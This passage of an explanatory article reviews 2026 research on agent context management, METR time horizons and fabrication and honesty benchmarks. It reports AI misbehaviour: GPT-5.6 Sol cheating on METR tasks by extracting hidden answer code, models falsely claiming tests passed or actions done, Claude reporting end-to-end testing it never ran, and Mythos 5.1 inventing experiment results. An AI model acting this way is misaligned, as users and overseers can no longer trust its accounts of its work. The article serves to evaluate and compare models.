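Some of the questions were within the models' ability, since the same model answered them correctly in other runs. Runs ended in surrender or an uncertain wrong answer more often as the transcript grew. Among transcripts of similar length, these endings were also more common when more of the steps had been failed attempts. This resembles self-conditioning, but it doesn't prove that the failed attempts caused the endings, since harder questions could cause both. Telling the models to continue searching barely helped. GLM-4.7's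 rate of these endings fell from 58.2% to 57.8%.

Xia and colleagues then kept the models fixed and tried seven ways of shortening the history. Some methods replaced the history with a summary after a set number of tokens or turns. Others deleted old search results and kept recent ones. In the last method, the main agent handed parts of the search to sub-agents, which returned only their conclusions. The table shows Qwen3.5's results on BrowseComp.

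| History | Correct | Gave up, or unsure and wrong | Hit a limit with no answer | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept in full | 35.0% | 53.4% | 0% | 21.7 |
| Summarized at 32,000 tokens | 46.6% | 2.4% | 38.0% | 57.7 |
| Recent results kept, with summaries | 48.2% | 16.2% | 17.6% | 46.8 |
| Divided among sub-agents | 54.0% | 6.4% | 30.4% | 57.4 |

With a shorter history, the model stopped giving up and often searched until its turns ran out. It found more answers but used more than twice as many tool calls, so part of the gain may come from the extra searching rather than from the quality of what remained in the window.

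To allow for this, the researchers let the ordinary agent try each question several times and chose its answer by vote, then compared the methods at equal numbers of tool calls. Shortening the history still did better on BrowseComp and a related benchmark, where agents often gave up early. On a third benchmark, where they gave up early less often, repeated attempts with the full history did as well or better.

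No method was best for every model. Averaged over the three benchmarks, sub-agents raised Qwen3.5's accuracy from 54.4% to 64.9%, the largest gain of any method. For GLM-4.7, sub-agents were the least useful of the seven methods, and a plain summary did best, raising accuracy from 51.8% to 60.4%. With sub-agents, the main agent must decide what to delegate and when, which probably demands more of the model than an automatic summary does.

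### Letting the agent choose when to compact

Most products compact an agent's history when it reaches a set length, whatever the agent is doing. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that was looking for the name of a mushroom and had confirmed facts that pointed to the Medusa mushroom. A badly timed summary dropped those facts, and the agent guessed the morel instead.

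Their alternative, SelfCompact, interrupts the agent at intervals and has it check its transcript against a short list of conditions. The agent should compact if it has finished part of the task or is nearing an answer, and continue if it is in the middle of a derivation or stuck. It has to quote evidence from the transcript for each condition. If it decides to compact, the same model writes the summary, and the agent resumes work from the original question and that summary.

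| Model | No compaction | At a fixed length | SelfCompact |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 36.6% ($0.13) | 41.5% ($0.05) | 46.4% ($0.07) |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 54.6% ($0.19) | 59.3% ($0.06) | 63.9% ($0.08) |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | 48.9% ($0.25) | 54.7% ($0.14) | 59.2% ($0.13) |

These are averages over three search benchmarks, with the cost per question in brackets. Compaction cost much less than no compaction because the program stopped resending stale history at every step. The paper's abstract says that SelfCompact matches or beats fixed-length summaries "at a fraction of the token cost", but in the paper's own table SelfCompact cost more than fixed-length summaries for two of the three models and only slightly less for the third.

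Without the list of conditions, GLM-4.7-Flash averaged 41.0% when it was allowed to compact at any point, no better than when it compacted at a fixed length. Li and colleagues conclude that these models can't reliably detect when their context has gone stale. They suggest that the leading commercial models might do this better without help, but they didn't test any.

Their experiments on competition mathematics show how much the timing of summaries matters. A small Qwen model summarized its work at fixed intervals, and the researchers recorded each time its answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The summaries were followed by 1,486 corrections and 1,009 new errors, so about two in five changes replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The summaries discarded so much good work that accuracy would have been 52.9% instead of 41.4% if the program had skipped the summary whenever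 the current answer was right. No real program can detect this reliably enough to match that figure.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

A model that searches well may still be unable to finish a day's work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures whole tasks by their *time horizon*, the length of task, in human expert time, that a model completes with a stated probability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. METR times professionals with about five years' experience on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then runs a model on each task six times and fits a curve that relates success to the human time. In a simple form, the curve is

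p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a human takes, h is the 50% horizon, and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 10 hours and b is 1, the model has an 80% chance of finishing a task of 2.5 hours. If b is 0.5, its 80% horizon is only 37.5 minutes.

The table gives METR's estimates as of February 2026, on its current set of tasks.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
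|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 4 minutes | 37 seconds |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | 4 minutes | 34 seconds |
| Claude 3 Opus (March 2024) | 4 minutes | 29 seconds |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 14 hours 30 minutes | 1 hour 3 minutes |

From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon grew about 220-fold and the 80% horizon about 100-fold. The exact figures are uncertain. In March, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had affected them. The current set has 228 tasks, of which only 31 take a human eight hours or longer (METR, 2026). For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the confidence interval was 2.3 times the estimate.

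METR (2026) found that fitting other reasonable curves would lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. If both changes applied in full to Opus 4.6, its 50% horizon would be about 9.4 hours and its 80% horizon about 2.1 hours. The 80% horizon would then have grown at least about as much as the 50% horizon, so the table is weak evidence that reliability lagged behind.

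ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, added the uncertainty in the human times and found that the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but their doubling time changed by less than 10%. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for models. A rise from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The models of 2023 and early 2024 were at the low end of that easier range, so some of the 220-fold growth was easy to achieve.

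### Above 16 hours

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks, and the newest models are at or beyond that point. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had run on the same program. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports that the model's time horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, with a confidence interval starting at five hours. If cheating counted as success, the result exceeded the reliable range.

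METR published new measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds much longer tasks and finds that exponential growth continues, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Citing The Information, Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a human about a working week, and that the length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

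A time horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes humans, and METR says that agents are typically several times faster than humans on tasks they complete. A model with a one-week horizon therefore can't necessarily run for a week without losing coherence. A thousand one-hour problems also don't make a thousand-hour task, because many people could do them in parallel. METR has in mind work such as debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. This work requires both coherence and skill, and a horizon doesn't measure them separately.

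The results for individual tasks suggest that skill matters a great deal. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its failures had come from random slips during long work, it would have had mixed results on most of these tasks.

### Half a million lines in 11 days

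One large project shows what good management of the work can make possible. In December 2025, Anthropic bought the company that makes Bun, a program for running JavaScript code. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, describes moving about 535,000 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude.

If a line of code averages ten tokens, the original program is more than five million tokens long, so no model could have read it all at once. Someone or something had to divide the work and keep the parts consistent. The port also suited an agent well, because the old program shows what each part of the new one should do, which makes errors easier to catch, and because much of a port can be split into separate pieces. By METR's definition, it may have been many shorter tasks rather than one enormous one. Sumner's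 employer sells the model, and one success doesn't show how often such projects fail. But a loss of coherence on the scale users reported in 2024 would have made this project impractical.

### Real work is harder than the benchmarks

METR's standard tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. Everyday work often isn't like that, and models do worse on it. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) measured how OpenAI's own researchers used agents. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents finished 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without human help. They did well at monitoring training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs a finished model.

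Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from these data and similar figures from Google that the METR chart badly overstates what agents can do. Naam puts the leading 80% horizon in September at 26.7 hours on METR's scale, which is 133 times the estimate of about 12 minutes for work inside OpenAI. Naam derived the 26.7 hours from models' scores on a different index, not METR's measurements, and it is far above the 16 hours beyond which METR considers its own results unreliable. The factor of 133 is doubtful, but a large gap between clean tasks and real ones is consistent with METR's findings.

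The gap is widest where success depends on judgement. In METR's November update, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees. These failures aren't necessarily losses of coherence, because a model can remember every instruction and still choose a poor question to study.

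### Better models, better management or more room

Larger windows alone helped least. Liu and colleagues had already found that a bigger window didn't help GPT-3.5-Turbo use text that fitted in the smaller one. GPT-4 Turbo's window was 16 times the size of GPT-4's, yet METR currently estimates a 50% horizon of 4 minutes for both. The comparison is imperfect, because a four-minute task seldom needs a large window, and METR's older set of tasks had shown a rise from 5 minutes to 9. But the agents that gave up on BrowseComp also had plenty of room in their windows. A large window mainly helps with material that has to be present all at once, such as a long contract or the recent history of a coding session.

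The evidence is clearest for context management, because researchers could change it and keep the same model. Changing it added about 9 to 10 points in the search experiments and 37 points to Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3. Improvements in the models seem to have added more. Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the default program, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored below 20%, apparently with the same program. The newer model therefore added more than 40 points before any change in context management. Summaries and notes also probably can't explain a 100-fold increase in time horizons, although METR's estimates include some of their benefit because it chooses a suitable program for each model.

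The two kinds of progress also depend on each other, because an agent that manages its own notes needs a model that can identify what to record. Qwen3.5 gained more from delegating to sub-agents than GLM-4.7 did, and letting GLM-4.7-Flash decide when to compact its context didn't help until the researchers told it what to look for.

### What chat users still run into

As in 2023, a chat app may behave differently from the model in published tests. OpenAI ran its benchmarks in a research environment or through its API, and it notes that ChatGPT's replies may differ because the app has other instructions and tools. It also says the GPT-5.6 Sol in ordinary ChatGPT chats differs slightly from the one developers get. The notes and searchable history it announced with Astra were for Codex. So a user whose long chat goes wrong in 2026 still can't be sure what text the model received.

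Li and colleagues cite users who complain that automatic summarizing, or compaction, removes important information when it comes at a bad moment. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a command that lets users start compaction themselves. Li and colleagues' experiments suggest using it after one part of the job is finished rather than in the middle of a calculation or an unsolved problem. A user whose agent has given up on a search is probably better off starting over with only the confirmed facts, since telling the agent to carry on made almost no difference in Xia and colleagues' tests.

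Even the strongest models can misread what a user wants. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had previously tested could solve, but it occasionally misinterpreted nuanced instructions. In a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success and information to focus on. A larger window or a better summary would have preserved those instructions but would not have made the model interpret them correctly.

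## What newer models changed in fabrication

Longer time horizons are little evidence about fabrication, because a model can follow every instruction in a week-long task and still put invented facts in the result. Newer models have much more factual knowledge than GPT-4 and make fewer mistakes on everyday questions. But some guess more often than their predecessors when they lack the answer, and the tests keep changing.

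### Factual questions in 2023 and 2024

In its technical report, OpenAI wrote that GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 on its own factuality tests, which used questions designed to trip models up. OpenAI kept the questions private, so outsiders can't test newer models on them.

SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in October 2024, gives a public baseline. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Karina et al., 2024) describes it. Each question has one short, stable answer, such as a name or a date, and the models answered from memory, without web search.

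| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | 1.0% | 39% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 28.9% | 36.1% | 35.0% | 44% |

GPT-4o gave more right answers than Claude but also 1.7 times as many wrong ones, because it almost never declined to answer. If each right answer earned a point and each wrong one lost a point, GPT-4o would score −23 per 100 questions and Claude −7. Both models would have done better in ordinary chats, since the researchers chose questions that GPT-4 tended to get wrong.

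By 2025, OpenAI's small model gpt-5-thinking-mini had cut the share of wrong answers to 26%. It did this entirely by declining to answer more often, since it got fewer questions right than GPT-4o.

### From o3 to GPT-5

In April 2025, OpenAI reported in the system card for o3 and o4-mini that o3 fabricated about twice as often as its predecessor, o1, on PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures that tests what a model remembers. The newer model answered more questions correctly than o1 (59% compared with 47%), but its fabrication rate was also higher (33% compared with 16%). The smaller o4-mini did worse than both, with 36% correct answers and a fabrication rate of 48%.

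If these figures are shares of all the questions, o3 answered 92 in every 100 and o1 answered 63. That would mean o3 gave 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones per 100 questions. OpenAI similarly explained that o3 makes more claims overall, and so makes more accurate claims and more false ones.

GPT-5 did much better on a different kind of test in August 2025. OpenAI used prompts that resembled real ChatGPT conversations and left web search on. In its thinking mode, GPT-5 made a major factual error in 4.8% of responses, compared with 22.0% for o3. Web search reduces the need to guess, so this result doesn't show that GPT-5 would have beaten o1 on PersonQA.

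Later versions didn't improve every time. Aigazine gives OpenAI's figures for three models on thousands of prompts that imitate ChatGPT conversations.

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

GPT-5.1 was less accurate than GPT-5. Aigazine describes GPT-5.2's improvement as roughly 30% to 40%, but its share of responses with a major error was only about a fifth lower than GPT-5's. GPT-5's rate was 7.3% in this test and 4.8% at its launch, so the prompts, the settings or the grading must have changed. OpenAI's grading model had web access in this test, but it is unclear whether the tested models did.

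Claimer's *Public evidence library* records OpenAI's statement that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer invented claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes questions about medicine, law and finance. This is a relative improvement, so the rate could have fallen from 20% to 9.5% or from 2% to 0.95%. In conversations where users had reported a factual error, the number of inaccurate claims fell by 37.3%.

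OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar test on conversations in which users had reported a mistake. Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to repeat the reported mistake. The gains were largest at the lowest reasoning settings. OpenAI warns that error rates on these conversations are much higher than in normal use.

The choice of conversations may also favour newer models, because the conversations come from users who caught earlier models making mistakes. A new model that made just as many mistakes, but on other questions, would look better on this set than the earlier ones.

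### How AA-Omniscience counts hallucinations

Tests that allow web search measure a mix of what a model knows and what it can find. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, has a benchmark that tests only what a model knows and whether it admits ignorance. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark's 6,000 questions, which cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The model gets no documents or tools and is told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

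A second model sorts the answers into four classes. One question, for example, asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The answer 24.8 is right, 25 is partly right and 28.0 is wrong, while a reply that the model would need to check a source counts as not attempted. The benchmark then calculates

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

The formula leaves out the right answers, so it gives the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not answer correctly. This can be far higher than the share of wrong answers among all questions.

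The current version is Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, released in October 2026 without the questions that had become too easy. Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September, has the highest accuracy, answering 68% of the questions correctly. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, is 46, so it got 22% wrong. It declined the other 10% or got them partly right. Its hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions it didn't get fully right, is 22/32, or about 69%.

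Google's Gemini 4 models decline to answer much more often. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong), at 54. Its hallucination rate is 11%, meaning it gave a wrong answer to 11% of the questions it didn't get right. These figures imply that it got about 59% of all questions right and 5% wrong.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate | Net score |
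|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | about 37% | 11% | 54 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | at most 49% | 2% to 4% | at least 48% | 4% | at most 46 |

Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. The limits in its row are inferred from its net score, which is not in the top three. Fable 5.1 is third with 46, and Argon would have overtaken it by answering more than about 49% of the questions correctly.

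Carbon gives about 9 fewer right answers than Fable 5.1 per 100 questions, but 17 fewer wrong ones. It is the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. That is probably true when the answer is a drug dose, but may not be when it is a list of ideas that someone will check anyway.

Newer models don't always have lower fabrication rates. Google's Carbon came out after Argon and has a higher rate, although it also has more knowledge. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* ranks that November model first for overall ability, but Jackson and colleagues found that overall ability does not reliably predict a low hallucination rate.

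### Why the model that knows most can have a high rate

Suppose a model gets 58 out of 100 questions right and 22 wrong, and declines 20. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't get right, which is 22/42, or 52%. If more training lets it correctly answer ten of the questions it used to decline, the rate rises to 22/32, or 69%, even though it gives no more wrong answers than before.

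When a model with broad knowledge fails a question, it is likely to have some information about the subject. Claude 3.5 Haiku's refusal mechanism switched off when it recognized a name, whether or not it had learned the requested fact. If larger models work similarly, recognizing more names could lead them to answer more questions they should decline, though nobody has shown this for Fable 5.1.

Some models guess more often than others. On the original version of the benchmark, GPT-5 and Grok 4 both got 39% right, but GPT-5's hallucination rate was 81% and Grok 4's was 64%. GPT-5 therefore answered about 49% of all the questions wrongly and Grok 4 about 39%. Claude 4.5 Haiku got only 16% right, but its hallucination rate was 26%. Jackson and colleagues found that larger open models were generally more accurate but did not have consistently lower hallucination rates.

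In Anthropic's models too, greater accuracy has not always meant less hallucination. Fable 5 ranked first for accuracy on AA-Omniscience but 15th for avoiding hallucination, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article on its release. Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards, reports results on four tests of memory. Claude Opus 4.8 had improved mainly by declining to answer when it was uncertain, while Mythos 5 improved by knowing more. Mythos 5 had the higher net score on all four tests but gave more wrong answers than Opus 4.8 on three of them.

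Fable 5.1 went further in that direction. Anthropic's *System Card* for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports that the new model declined fewer questions than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was slightly lower, but within the margin of error. For a user who can't check the answers, the change brought no clear benefit.

Some answers marked wrong in AA-Omniscience are incomplete rather than invented. The grading instructions treat "1.5" as incorrect when the full version number is 1.5.0, even though they describe that answer as correct but incomplete. GPT-5 generated and filtered the questions, which Jackson and colleagues acknowledge could favour models from the same family. These details should not change the ranking of models with very different rates, but they may matter when the gap is only a few points.

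### What models say about their own work

In a long task, a false report that the tests passed usually does more damage than a wrong date, because the user will plan the next step around that report. Developers now check whether models make such false reports. In OpenAI's test of whether a model misdescribes its own capabilities, GPT-6 Astra made misleading claims in 4.2% of cases, down from 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

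The exact size of that improvement is doubtful. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the announcement and found that the figures first appeared as 4.2% and 12.2%, changed to 2% and 9.4% within hours, and had changed back by the following evening. The revised figures would have made the improvement almost fivefold.

OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points from run to run. But a difference of 2.2 points is more than half of Astra's rate. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy pointed out that the system card doesn't give the number of test items, so readers can't calculate a margin of error. The safest conclusion is that Astra did better than Sol in both sets of figures.

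Two other OpenAI tests more closely resemble long tasks. One used coding tasks chosen to elicit false reports, such as claims to have completed an action, checked a result or left a job running in the background. Sol made such claims four times as often as Astra. In the other, the model needed to search the web but the search tool was unavailable. Sol failed to mention this in its final answer ten times as often as Astra.

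These ratios don't measure how often users encounter the problem. OpenAI selected the coding tasks to provoke dishonesty, so it doesn't expect the same rates in real use. It also ran both tests without the standard instructions its products use to discourage such claims. But the test with the broken search tool closely resembles a situation where a chatbot says it checked a supplier's prices online when it couldn't.

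#### Missing files and tools

Anthropic's June card includes two tests in which a model lacks something it needs. In one, the user asks it to run code, read a file or query a database, but it has no tool to do so. In the other, the user mentions something that isn't there, such as an attachment or an earlier conversation. An honest response would point out what is missing. Each test has 500 prompts, and the table gives the share of prompts on which each model made something up.

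| Model | No such tool | Missing attachment or reference |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 15% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 11% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5% | 9% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 13% | 18% |

Mythos 5 fabricated about three times as often as Mythos Preview when an attachment or reference was missing. Preview had come out in April with the best results of any Claude model on nearly every measure of honesty, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of its system card. Anthropic's explanation is that Mythos 5 is more inclined to try to answer than to decline, which also raised its score on factual questions.

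The missing-reference test resembles what happens when a chat app drops old messages. If a user asks the model to stay within "the budget we agreed" after the app has removed the message about £40,000, the model can't see the figure and should ask for it. In the test, Mythos 5 invented what was missing in nearly one in five cases.

Neither column measures how often the models fabricate in ordinary use. Anthropic built the tool test from prompts on which an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, had fabricated, so it leaves out the requests that Opus 4.6 handled honestly. Users also seldom ask a model to read a file without providing one.

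#### Reports on finished work

A third Anthropic test gives the model a transcript of a coding job with obvious failures, such as failing tests or a missing feature, and asks for a summary. Sometimes the user adds that the job looks well done. The model counts as dishonest if it doesn't volunteer the failures. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) gives a dishonesty rate of 4.6% for the June model and 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Opus 4.8 did slightly better than Mythos 5.

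This is a large improvement on a test that imitates a common situation, but the transcripts were unusual. Anthropic took them from earlier training runs in which the original model had misled the user, which helps explain the high rate for Sonnet 4.6. They were also shorter than the transcripts from real use in which Anthropic has seen similar failures. Anthropic expects the ranking of models to hold in practice but cautions that its short tests of diligence predict behaviour in long tasks less well.

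Anthropic's staff did encounter these failures in real work. The June card describes one case in which Claude falsely reported testing its work end to end, and another in which it announced a security problem based on a test it had never run. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), a commentary on the card, reports that Anthropic's account of such problems drew on 886 real internal sessions. Recurring patterns included skipping checks that would have taken almost no effort and presenting guesses as facts.

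By September, Anthropic was reporting that Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to claim it had finished a task when it hadn't, or to misreport the contents of files and tool results. The finding came from about 4,100 simulated investigations per model. Anthropic designed many of the scenarios to provoke bad behaviour, so the scores are useful mainly for comparing models. The investigations also included few very long sessions.

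In Anthropic's training records, an automated check flagged runs in which the model's final report clearly contradicted what it had done. On tasks that the older models had also trained on, the check flagged 0.18% of Mythos 5.1's runs and 0.59% of Opus 4.6's. Other recent models ranged from 0.16% to 0.30%, so Mythos 5.1 was near the best of them but not clearly ahead. The true rates are probably higher, because the check catches only clear-cut cases.

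In a chat with no tools for running code, an early version of Mythos 5.1 wrote two computer opponents for a browser game and reported that "in my runs v2 wins decisively". It had not run any code. Anthropic used a second system to translate the model's internal activity at that point into words, and the translation described a made-up account of an experiment. This suggests that the model represented the claim internally as made up while writing it, which ignorance of a fact can't explain. The translation is also a model's output, so it is weaker evidence than the transcript.

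Mythos 5.1 did worse than other recent Claude models on another measure of honesty. It complied more often when a developer's instructions asked it to assert something false that it considered fairly harmless, such as that the moon landing was fake. Anthropic found that the model identified these claims as false in its reasoning. A test that counts only unprompted inventions would miss this behaviour.

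### Why no single rate runs from 2023 to 2026

Most of these percentages have different denominators, and some measure different things altogether.

| Test | What the rate counts | Where the answers come from |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Wrong answers among all questions | Memory |
| PersonQA | Fabricated answers about public figures | Memory |
| ChatGPT-style prompts, GPT-5 launch | Responses with a major factual error | Memory and web search |
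| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Wrong answers among those not fully right | Memory |
| OpenAI's capability test | Misleading claims about what the model can do | The model's account of itself |
| Anthropic's coding summaries | Summaries that leave out failures | A transcript in the context window |

GPT-6 Astra's 4.2%, Gemini 4 Argon's 4% and GPT-5's 4.8%, for example, can't be compared directly because they measure different things. Astra's figure concerns claims about its own capabilities, Argon's concerns questions it failed to answer correctly, and GPT-5's is the share of its responses that contained a major error.

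The figures are still hard to compare after conversion to a common formula. By Artificial Analysis' definition, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's hallucination rate on SimpleQA would be 36.1/71.1, or 51%, which is lower than Fable 5.1's 69%. Yet Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 36% of its questions wrongly, and Fable 5.1 only 22%. The two models also faced different questions, and only AA-Omniscience's published instructions told the model that admitting ignorance was better than answering wrongly.

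Scores on benchmarks with the same name aren't always comparable. Anthropic's September card gives Mythos 5.1 a net score of 0.57 on AA-Omniscience, equivalent to 57 on Artificial Analysis' scale, while Fable 5.1 scores 46 on version 1.1. The gap comes from differences in testing, not a decline in the model. Anthropic used only the public questions, about a tenth of the original set, and version 1.1 has fewer easy questions. Some of Fable's requests on sensitive subjects also go to another Claude model, so its score may include a few of that model's answers.

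Developers keep replacing their tests because a set of questions no longer separates models once most of them do well on it. The next set then concentrates on what current models get wrong. GPT-4's mistakes shaped SimpleQA, and Opus 4.6's shaped Anthropic's test of missing tools. Companies also withdraw old models. Anthropic retired both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2025, so its customers can't run them on a test written in 2026.

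The best net score on AA-Omniscience rose from 4.8 in November 2025 to 54 a year later. At the earlier date, only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a model that declined every question would have come fourth. The later score is from a version with harder questions, which lowered most models' scores, so the change of questions can't explain the rise.

Memorized test questions probably don't explain the increase either. Artificial Analysis found that 86 models scored almost the same on the public and private questions, with an average difference of 0.2 points. But the benchmark's creators had selected questions that were difficult for the models of 2025, which left later models more room to improve. The increase in net score is good evidence that the best models now give more right answers for each wrong one, but it doesn't show that they fabricate less in every kind of work.

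The most useful measure for long tasks would count fabrications in the finished work. Artificial Analysis now does something close to this with 120 private legal tasks from the software company Harvey. Three judges check each document against its sources, and one serious fabrication reduces the task's score to zero, even if the work meets every other requirement.
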